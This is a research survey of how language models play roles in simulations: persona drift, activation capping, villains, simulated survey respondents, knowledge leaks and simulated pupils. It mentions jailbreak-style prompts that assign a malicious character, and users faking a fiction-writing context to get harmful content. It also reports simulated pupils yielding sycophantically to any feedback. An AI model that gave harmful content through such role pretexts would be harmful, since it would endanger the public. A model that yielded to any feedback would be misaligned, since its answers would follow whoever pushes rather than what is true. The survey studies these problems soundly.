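Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that customers echo more because developers train models to serve people, with the human as the customer and the model as the helper. A model playing the customer may therefore slip back into helping, especially when its partner's messages arrive where a user's messages normally go. *ISE* (2026), which presents a method for producing training conversations, reports the same tendency in simulated users and instructs them to keep to the user's side of the exchange.

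Helpfulness is a handicap in other roles too. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the more helpful a model is, the worse it plays the user's enemy.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and used a language model to discard answers that were out of character. For the remaining answers, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and averaged them into one list per character.

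These lists varied most along a range from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to characters resembling an assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the model's average activation in its default character minus its average activation across all the characters it fully played. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual assistant character.

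They then tracked the models' positions during conversations with simulated users. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away from it, and in some of these the models then encouraged delusions or social isolation. A model's position depended strongly on the latest user message and hardly at all on its previous position.

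To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a floor, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the activation, *v* the axis and τ the floor, the new activation is:

$$h' = h + \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\ 0)\,v$$

The formula moves the model up to the floor when it is below it, and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The settings were chosen using these same tests, so the result is probably slightly overstated.

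A floor of this kind would not help a customer agent and might make echoing worse, because it holds the model near the assistant role, and an echoing customer already seems to be moving towards that role. Nobody has confirmed this shift, since Shekkizhar and colleagues did not examine activations.

Pushing the model the other way causes different problems. When Lu and colleagues did this with a Qwen model they had told to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. When they pushed further, the models often became mystical or theatrical.

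### Are rare roles harder to play?

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compared well-known characters with unknown ones, which comes close to testing the 2023 survey's prediction about roles that are rare on the web. On one benchmark, their scores differed by at most 0.07 points. On another, the unknown characters tended to score slightly higher, though the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Scores depended much more on whether the character was moral.

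This counts against the survey's prediction, but an unknown character can still have a common job and an ordinary personality. An unfamiliar occupation might be harder.

Echoing suggests revising the prediction, because models lose the customer role even though customers are common in web text. How often a model has had to play a role in its later training as an assistant may matter more than how often that role appears in web text.

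### What the remedies achieve

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious remedy, repeating the role, on recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four model judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, so most of the assigned character had disappeared.

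Repeating the full description slowed the later part of this decline by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27% and used far less text. Reminding the model only when the judges detected drift worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

In a third method, a separate model examined which symptoms had faded and wrote a correction for the student's next reply. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the average score still ended at 18.9. The method also requires a lot of work from the judges, who filled in 28 questionnaires for every 14 replies by the student. Since the corrections drew on the same questionnaire that graded the outcome, part of the gain may come from tailoring the replies to that questionnaire.

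The way a reminder enters the conversation also matters. Leins and colleagues inserted theirs for one reply and then removed it. Salesforce attached reminders to the agents' own earlier messages, but the agents began copying them into what they sent to their partners, and echoing continued.

Salesforce had more success with structured replies. Each agent had to fill in a field stating its role before writing its message, which adds only a few words and puts the role right next to the new text. Echoing fell to 9%. However, Salesforce tested this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because Gemini 2.5 could not combine the format with tools. The 9% therefore excludes the model that echoed most and isn't directly comparable with the averages for all models.

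Luo and Laban's remedy takes even less work. In many simulations, both agents receive the same transcript with the same speaker labels, so one of them can see its partner's lines marked as its own. They relabelled the speakers in each agent's transcript as "self" and "partner". Human reviewers had found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the models, and found none after the change, though a model judge still flagged 3% to 24%. Relabelling is a good fix for a faulty harness, but it can't prevent all echoing, because Salesforce's agents each kept their own version of the history and still echoed.

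Fine-tuning may address the cause more directly, since it can train a model on roles other than the assistant. Leins and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues in which training that rewarded consistency reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and the computing power to train it, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

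Changing activations or attention also requires that access, but no retraining. The settings may not carry over to new conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors calibrated in English did not transfer to other languages. For a company that rents its models, the cheapest first steps are to label speakers correctly and state the role in each reply.

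## Playing villains and answering as other people

A simulated society needs people who cheat, lie and do harm, as well as mostly decent characters such as customers and hotel clerks. Wang and colleagues called this need generalised human alignment and doubted that models trained towards one set of values could meet it, but they had no measurements. Since then, researchers have tested models as villains from novels and as substitutes for real people in surveys and experiments. In both roles, the models fail to reproduce a good deal of human variety.

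### Heroes, egoists and villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested leading chatbots on 800 fictional characters. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort characters into four moral levels. Paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, are selfless and heroic. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and villains, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people. Villains made up only 2.6% of the original collection, so Yi and colleagues built a test set with 200 characters from each level, in 325 scenes.

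Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with instructions to perform as "an expert actor". A language model then looked for moments when the performance didn't fit the character and gave each one a deduction from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The final score was:

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

*D* is the sum of the deductions, *D_m* is the largest one, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. In one scene from a fantasy novel, Claude Opus 4.1 played Maeve, a manipulative queen, and lost 5 points for giving away vital information and 3 for snarling with rage. If she spoke ten times, the score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5, or 2.

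Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed-but-good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop is between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. This is a bigger problem for simulating a society than a weakness confined to villains would be, because selfish people are more common than villains.

The villain traits with the highest average penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Models often replaced scheming with open aggression. Maeve's scene should have been a wary encounter with a rival king, but Claude turned it into a shouting match, while GLM-4.6 kept it a battle of wits. Simple thugs were often easier to play. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, compared with 3.70 for Kate, the cold schemer in *East of Eden*.

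General ability didn't predict skill at playing villains. Yi and colleagues compared their results with Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. GLM-4.6 came first as a villain but tenth in Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on shared first place in Arena but came 14th as a villain. Across all 18 entries, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). All of these models were strong, so a comparison that included weak ones might well show some relationship.

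### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame the models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness and so may suppress deceit and selfishness even in fiction. The traits the models played worst fit this explanation, as does the low ranking of the Claude models, which the researchers describe as known for strong safety alignment.

Other results fit the safety-training explanation less well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worse than any Claude model, but Yi and colleagues don't single out either for strict safety training. Loyalty was also hard to play, though no safety rule discourages it. Its average penalty among paragons was 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruelty among villains. Some traits may be hard to convey in a short scene.

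The scoring could also contribute to the gap. Every turn of speech earns a bonus, so villains would score lower if they spoke less often than heroes. The judge is also a language model, so if safety training distorts how models represent villains, it could distort the judge's scores too.

The gap between decent and selfish characters is fairly convincing, since it appeared under different prompts and with reasoning on or off. The explanation for it is still a good guess. A direct test would have the same model play the same villains before and after its safety training. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) comes closest to this test. It describes an early simulation whose designers tried to "de-harmless" their model. They warned that the simulated people might still be unrealistically rational and might begin to behave alike in long runs.

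### A thousand people and their agents

Novels provide profiles for agents to play, but no real people to compare them with. With surveys, researchers can put the same question to a person and to an agent imitating that person, which they call silicon sampling. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that correlations between simulated and human answers reached 0.90 to 0.94 in an early GPT-3 experiment with participants in the American National Election Studies. Many other researchers took up the method.

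*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers then gave a model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person. Both the people and the agents simulating them answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and the people answered them again two weeks later.

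The agents chose the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. People don't always agree with themselves, however, and after two weeks they repeated only 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

News reports of an "85% accurate" copy of a person are based on this figure, but the agent still gets almost a third of the answers wrong. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 14 points.

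Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave each agent, or "digital twin", one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from privacy preferences to willingness to share misinformation. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the person's and the twin's responses, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

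The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. Park and colleagues had found much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across all the questions one person answered. Because nearly everyone approves of some things and disapproves of others, an agent can do well on that measure by giving typical answers. Peng and colleagues checked, for each question, whether the people who scored high also had twins who scored high, which is much closer to what a researcher wants from a copy of an individual.

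### Why a matching average can mislead

Suppose ten people rate a plan for a new stadium from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). Two answer 1, six answer 3 and two answer 5. The table compares them with two imaginary panels of twins. In panel A, every twin answers 3. Panel B has the right number of each answer, but the four twins who answer 1 or 5 all represent people who answered 3.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
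|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 3 | 1.26 | | |
| Panel A | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Panel B | 3 | 1.26 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both panels match the average exactly. Panel A contains nobody who cares about the stadium, yet it has the higher accuracy, because an answer in the middle is never far from anyone's real answer. A model can therefore score higher on accuracy by removing variety. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports three measures for this reason: accuracy, correlation, and the twins' standard deviation divided by the people's. Panel A would score 0 on the last measure and panel B would score 1. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the twins were less varied than the people they copied.

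Too little variety also makes experimental effects look larger. Researchers usually report an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. If a message shifts people's opinions by half a point and their standard deviation is 1, the effect is 0.5. Agents that reproduce the same shift with a standard deviation of 0.25 show an effect of 2. This may partly explain why agents exaggerated effects in the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated. In one, the effect was 0.40 among people and 1.48 among agents, and in another, 0.33 and 2.97.

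A simulated panel can match the public's answers to each question and still combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Suppose half the public supports both gun control and higher taxes, and the other half opposes both. If half the panel supported only gun control and the other half supported only higher taxes, the totals for each question would be right, but no panel member would share both views with anyone in the real public.

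Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure for this problem. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point, and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of those distances, so that the measure reflects the people whom the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the same quantity among the real people:

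$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}(\text{human to simulated})}{d^{95}(\text{human to human})}$$

A value near 1 means the simulated group covers the population about as well as another sample of real people would. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program did better, scoring 1.16. It drew each answer at random from the real answers to that question, with nothing to make a simulated person's answers coherent. It also beat all six models on a second survey.

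The program had an unfair advantage because it used the answers of the people it was trying to match. Some language models matched or slightly beat it when they were larger, reasoned more or had a full record of earlier answers. None did as well as a statistical model that also accounted for which answers tend to go together. On the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people who each resembled a real person, but they clustered around typical profiles and left unusual people without a counterpart. On the election survey, some other models produced simulated people unlike anyone in the sample.

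### Simulated Republicans, simulated Democrats

Lost variety often takes the form of stereotypes. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested simulated surveys in 2026. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

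An overall average can hide this completely. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy. If the simulation changes those figures to 90% and 10%, overall support is still 50%, but the gap between the parties grows from 20 percentage points to 80. The simulation also removes most of the disagreement inside each party, so a campaign using it to look for persuadable voters would find hardly any.

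Simulated respondents can be accurate on familiar questions and still do badly on new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, they came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is less damning. It gives a typical error of 8.3 points for simulated data across 14 races in November 2026, against 6.4 for polling averages. That gap is small, and 14 races are too few to settle the matter.

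Repeating a simulation won't expose these errors. Four German researchers surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and produced 21 simulated versions of the survey with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break research blog, 2026) reports that the simulated samples could get better at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human ones. A company that checks only whether its simulated customers give the same answers a week later could therefore place too much trust in wrong results.

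### Classic experiments with simulated participants

Social scientists often care more about whether an experiment has an effect than about individual answers. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 well-known experiments published between 1946 and 2007, including studies of framing, trust and first impressions. The researchers gave the original materials to as many agents as there had been human participants, then applied the original statistical tests to the agents' answers.

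Researchers tested ten models with four kinds of prompt. The first did not describe the participant, and the second instructed the model to act as a human participant. The third added details such as age and occupation, and the fourth added a life story to those details.

One score measures whether people and agents lead to the same conclusion. Let π_h be the probability that the effect exists, judging from the human data, and π_a the same probability judging from the agents' data. In its simplest form, the score for one test is the probability that both support the same conclusion:

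$$\text{agreement} = \pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the agents' data make it only 10% likely, the score is about 0.11. The full version also penalises agents that show the effect in reverse. The human effects in these studies are strong, so a good simulation could score close to 1. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details, scored 0.53, and the average was about 0.40. Rewording the prompts moved scores by at most 8.8 percentage points, so wording can't explain most of the shortfall.

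On individual tests, agents usually either matched the human result closely or missed it almost completely, so these averages don't mean that they half-reproduced each effect. A researcher with a new experiment has no obvious way to know whether agents will match the human result or miss it.

The other score compares the sizes of effects. It multiplies the correlation between human and agent effects by a factor that falls when the agents' effects are too large, too small or too spread out. The best agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 told only to act as a participant, scored 0.265. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect repetition with real people would score about 0.93 rather than 1, because samples vary by chance. No agent's correlation exceeded 0.31, so the strongest effects in people were mostly not the strongest in agents. Someone using agents to choose the most promising of several health campaigns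 could easily pick the wrong one.

This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.98 between human and agent effects. But they had only five experiments, and the human effect was 9.45 in one and below 1 in the rest. A single point that extreme nearly guarantees a high correlation. The correlation across the other four is about 0.75, and four experiments are very weak evidence either way.

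Adding demographic details to the characters improved agreement for nine of the ten models, but adding the life stories helped some models and hurt others. Liu and colleagues also tried to create variety by picking one of the ten models at random for each answer. Agreement fell to between 0.27 and 0.37, because models don't differ from one another in the same ways people do.

### Should a model be able to play a bomber?

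Better villains and more varied respondents would make simulations more useful, but they might also make models more dangerous. In favor of allowing them, Wang and colleagues argue that watching a simulated bomber could help people stop a real one. Peng and colleagues likewise count the ability to simulate harmful situations without ethical risk among the method's advantages. Simulations with only decent people would also err in a predictable direction. If simulated citizens rarely lie, a weak policy against fraud will look effective in the simulation but fail when a government adopts it.

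When a language model simulates someone making a plan, it produces a real plan, so a workable bomb design is as dangerous in a simulation's records as anywhere else. People who want harmful answers already ask models to play malicious characters, which is why Lu and colleagues used such prompts to test activation capping. A convincing manipulator can also do harm without any technical knowledge, for example by manipulating real users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a figure of more than 25 million monthly users for the service, which is especially popular with adolescents and with elderly people living alone.

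Simulated attackers are also hard to validate, because researchers have few real bombers to compare them with, whereas simulated voters can be checked against real ones. A vivid performance may persuade people that they have learned how attackers behave when they have only seen what a model writes about attackers. Agents match even ordinary people badly, whose answers are easy to collect, so there is good reason not to base security policy on simulated attackers yet.

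Yi and colleagues propose training models to use context to distinguish fictional villainy from real harm, so that a model could write a dishonest character's dialogue without helping a user deceive anyone. They suggest that GLM-4.6 may already do this better than other models, but they didn't test whether its skill at playing villains came with weaker safeguards. Users can also easily fake the context by claiming to be writing a novel.

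Restrictions on access are harder to evade. Park and colleagues let researchers freely see their agents' combined answers, but require a review before anyone can ask individual agents new questions, to protect the privacy of the people they interviewed. A laboratory could use the same arrangement for a model that plays dangerous characters.

Many simulations could also work without a model that gives dangerous instructions. The models in the villain experiment had the most trouble portraying selfishness, hypocrisy and deceit, which seldom requires instructions for a weapon. A developer could let a model play a tax cheat or a lying salesman for researchers while still withholding the design of a bomb. This would not be enough for someone who wants to simulate a bombing in detail, and a model that lies well could still harm the public if it were used outside the laboratory.

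The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but it would still object to simulated respondents because it holds that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think.

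## Simulated people who know too much

A simulated person can also fail by knowing things the real person could not. In Wang and colleagues' example of simulated film viewers, a model playing a viewer may avoid a film that critics hated. The choice looks like the viewer's taste but may come from reviews the viewer never read.

Researchers often test simulated viewers on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of a million film ratings that may also have been in the models' training data. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates for this dataset of about 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for Llama 3.1 405B.

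*Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether simulated viewers could tell the films a person had watched from other films. When the other films were random, the agents did best when given only each film's popularity. When the other films had similar popularity and ratings, performance collapsed whatever information the agents had. In the first test, they had largely been picking popular films. Real viewers also know which films are popular, so this isn't necessarily a leak, but it shows how easily general knowledge of films can be mistaken for knowledge of a person.

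One way around the problem is to use films the model doesn't know. *SimUSER* (2025) asked a model to place each film in one of 18 genres and kept only the films it misclassified. Errors in the simulated ratings then rose for every method tested. So some of the knowledge that makes a simulated viewer unrealistic also helps it predict ratings. A model needs to know something about a film to rate it, since people rate films after watching them, but it should not have that knowledge when choosing what to watch.

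### Harry Potter at eleven

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the same ability with characters from novels. The researchers placed each of 14 characters from four series, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, at a particular moment in the story and wrote 10,895 questions. One asks Harry, in his first year at school, who his wife is. Others concern events the character missed, such as Harry receiving the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, which Ron saw but Hermione did not.

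The prompt told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers using a note on what the character could know. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o kept to the character's knowledge in 90% of questions about events the character had witnessed, 74% of questions about events the character had missed and 46% of questions about the future.

Newer models still have this problem. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked models playing 40 real and fictional characters whether they had heard of something outside the character's time or world. Separately, it asked them a factual question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of five choices. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined the factual question only 45.2% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94.0% and 64.4%.

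The right answer to the yes-or-no question was always "no", so a model that always said "no" would score perfectly. A multiple-choice question also looks like an exam, which may encourage models to answer. Both features could widen the gap.

To check whether the forbidden answers came from real knowledge, Han and colleagues then asked for the same facts while the model played the person the facts were about. GPT-5.5 had given 519 correct answers that its characters should not have known, and it passed this check for 510 of them. GPT-4o had given only 60 such answers, although it broke the limit more often than GPT-5.5. Most of GPT-4o's failures on these questions must therefore have been wrong answers, which break character but don't reveal hidden knowledge.

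### Forecasting last year's news

Checking a prediction about next year takes a year, so researchers who test forecasts would like to ask models about past events and tell them to pretend not to know the outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the outcomes came before the end of every model's training data, and 276 came after it. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes.

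Li and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. If models could forget on request, they would score about the same on both sets of questions.

Without the instruction, they averaged 0.11 on events from their training period and 0.24 on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars take up much more of the training text.

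The later questions do not seem to have been much harder, since human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with early predictions scoring 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on events from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly the better forecaster on events that neither model could know.

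Reading a model's reasoning rarely exposes the leak. When Li and colleagues gave the instruction and asked for written reasoning, about 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. For example, a Gemini model estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It mentioned a historical rate of around 10–20%, then forecast 4%. The lower figure may reflect how bitter the war was, or the model's knowledge that no ceasefire came. A single forecast can't show which, so researchers have to compare scores over many questions.

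### Pupils who correct themselves

A model simulating a pupil has to pretend to lack a skill, which may be harder than pretending not to know a fact, because the model can work out the right answer at any moment. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, and developers use them to test tutoring software. Both need pupils who correct their mistakes only when they are taught well.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, measured this directly. Suppose a pupil says that 82 − 25 = 63, because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher might explain borrowing, address a different mistake, or just say that the answer is wrong. Only the explanation of borrowing deals with the misconception, so the pupil should mostly change their answer after that. The selective flip score compares how often simulated pupils switch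 to the right answer:

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

*F_T* is the share of simulated pupils that switch after feedback on their actual misconception, *F_M* the share that switch after feedback on a different one, and *F_G* the share that switch after hearing only that they are wrong. A perfectly selective pupil would score 1. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, respectively, for a score of about 0.02. None of the seven models scored above 0.14. The weakest model scored slightly higher than most, probably because it couldn't always find the right answer without help.

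This test is a little unfair because the prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Do and colleagues also didn't compare the models with real pupils, and some children do get a sum right when told to try again. But when asked to explain the wrong answer first, the stronger models often described the misconception correctly and still abandoned it after any feedback.

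Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils whose prompts specified their misconceptions. They examined 130 conversations with human teachers, all chosen because the pupil had departed from its profile at least once, so the study can't show how often pupils do this. In the subtraction lessons, 67% of the departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil should have lacked. In another 12%, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned when it wasn't supposed to.

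They then repeated the teachers' questions that had led to such errors. In the subtraction lessons, GPT-5.3 went beyond the pupil's knowledge 62% of the time when it saw the question alone, and 88% when it also saw the original conversation. The errors came from conversations with this same model, which makes that result more likely, but most of the other models followed a similar pattern. Testing a simulated pupil with single questions will probably make it look more reliable than it is in a lesson.

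### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

Telling a model to ignore a fact changes its prompt but not its weights, the numbers set in training that hold what it has learned. The model can follow the instruction by not stating the fact. It is much harder for the model to work out what else it would have believed if it had never learned the fact.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), researchers told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed since then, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model that knows nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. It can only answer 2021 if it knows about the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention.

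Models that reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues found the opposite in forecasting, where the gap that remained after the instruction was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064). The tasks may explain the difference. The Olympics question depends on one later event and offers two answers, so a model can identify the event and work out the expected answer. A forecast about a war may draw on hundreds of later facts, each with a small influence.

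A leak can also come from the prompt. In many games and simulations, the harness sends the model a description of the whole scene, including things its character can't perceive. Zhang (2026) wrote 480 such scenes for *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to tell a companion what they said.

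Each scene has a twin with a different hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies named a fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they named one from the twin:

$$\text{net use} = P(\text{own scene's fact}) - P(\text{twin's fact})$$

Guesses hit both equally often and cancel out, so any remaining difference shows that the hidden fact influenced the replies. Across 11 models with public weights, net use averaged 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. One character replied, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Yet when asked out of character, most of these models could correctly state what the character perceived.

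Zhang suggests that models write a role as they would write a story, and fiction writers often tell readers what the characters have missed. When models were asked to write a character's line from the position of the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much knowledge the character lacked as when they played the character. This fits Zhang's explanation but doesn't prove it.

The failure isn't inevitable, since five of the six proprietary models tested had a net use of 9 points or less in these scenes. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 points to 3 in one condition when it reasoned more. But a model that did well in one format could do worse in another. In a second set of scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, layout and question.

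### Hints and filters

The *TimeChara* and forecasting prompts already set a limit on what the character knows, which is the simplest remedy, but the models still used knowledge beyond it. Ahn and colleagues got better results by splitting up the task. One call to the model identifies the book and chapter a question concerns and checks whether that chapter comes after the character's present. If it does, the harness adds a specific warning to the prompt. Otherwise, another call checks whether the character was at the scene.

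With these hints, GPT-4o's success on questions about the future rose from 46% to 94.5%. But the method required extra model calls for every question, and success on events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83% because the checks were sometimes wrong. Simply giving GPT-4 Turbo relevant passages from the novels lowered its score on questions about the future from 46.5% to 33.5%, since the passages could come from later in the story.

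This method needs questions that the model can place in a story, and a forecast has no chapter to look up. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that when a model has to pretend its knowledge ends at an earlier date, prompts that make it recall knowledge before answering work better than direct or step-by-step prompts, especially on indirect questions.

The most reliable remedy in Zhang's tests was to leave the hidden fact out of the prompt. A game already records who saw and heard what, so the harness can describe only what the character noticed, for example that Alex seems to be putting something away. This reduced average net use from 61 points to zero, and characters still used the facts they were allowed to know. When the models did the filtering themselves, they also removed much of the permitted information. Developers could apply the same kind of filter to the simulated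 customers they use to test agents.

*Staying In Character* (2026) applies a similar idea to novels, by limiting a character's memory to what that character could know at a given point in the story. Its test has 2,442 questions that the character should answer and 1,944 that it should refuse. A good test needs both kinds, because a character that refused everything would get full marks on a test with only questions to refuse.

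A filter can remove a fact from the prompt but not from the model. Zhang made up the hidden facts, so the models could get them only from the prompt, but a model playing Harry Potter has already learned the plot in training.

### Training a character not to understand

Character-LLM, a 2023 project by Shao and colleagues, trained models to be particular people, such as Beethoven. The training text included scenes from the person's life and scenes in which the person fails to understand a mention of something outside their world. The project's test was fairly easy. Ahn and colleagues found that only 57 of its 1,307 questions concerned the future, and these were about distant eras or other stories, such as asking Beethoven to write Python code. A model that has learned not to understand Python may still reveal the next year's events when it plays Harry Potter at eleven. Training is also expensive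 when characters change over time, and Ahn and colleagues considered it impractical for the 219 moments in their own test.

ERABAL, a 2024 method from Tang and colleagues, instead aims to improve role-playing in general. It generates conversations that test the limits of what a character knows, then trains a model to prefer replies that stay within the role. It improved scores on several role-playing tests with fewer training conversations than leading methods. But these tests measure what a character says, so they could miss hidden knowledge that affects a choice of film or a forecast.

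Do and colleagues trained their simulated pupils on examples, written by GPT-4o-mini, of pupils who accept relevant feedback and question or resist the rest. This training raised the selective flip score of Qwen3-4B by 0.56 on arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a second set with finer distinctions between misconceptions, where Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.09. Further training with rewards for selective switching usually helped a little more, and the improvement carried over from one set of problems to the other.

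These simulated pupils can still subtract, but they have learned when to answer as if they couldn't. They learned this from another model's portrayal of a stubborn child, so a high score doesn't mean they respond to teaching as real children do.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A more thorough approach is to train the model without any later text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913.

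The table shows Luo and colleagues' results on two common tests. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Random guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
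| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Qwen3-4B is less than a third the size of Talkie and far more capable. Part of the difference may come from the tests, which use modern language and subjects, but usable old text is also scarce. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers a twin with the same design and amount of training computation to help separate the effect of old text from that of size in comparisons with modern models.

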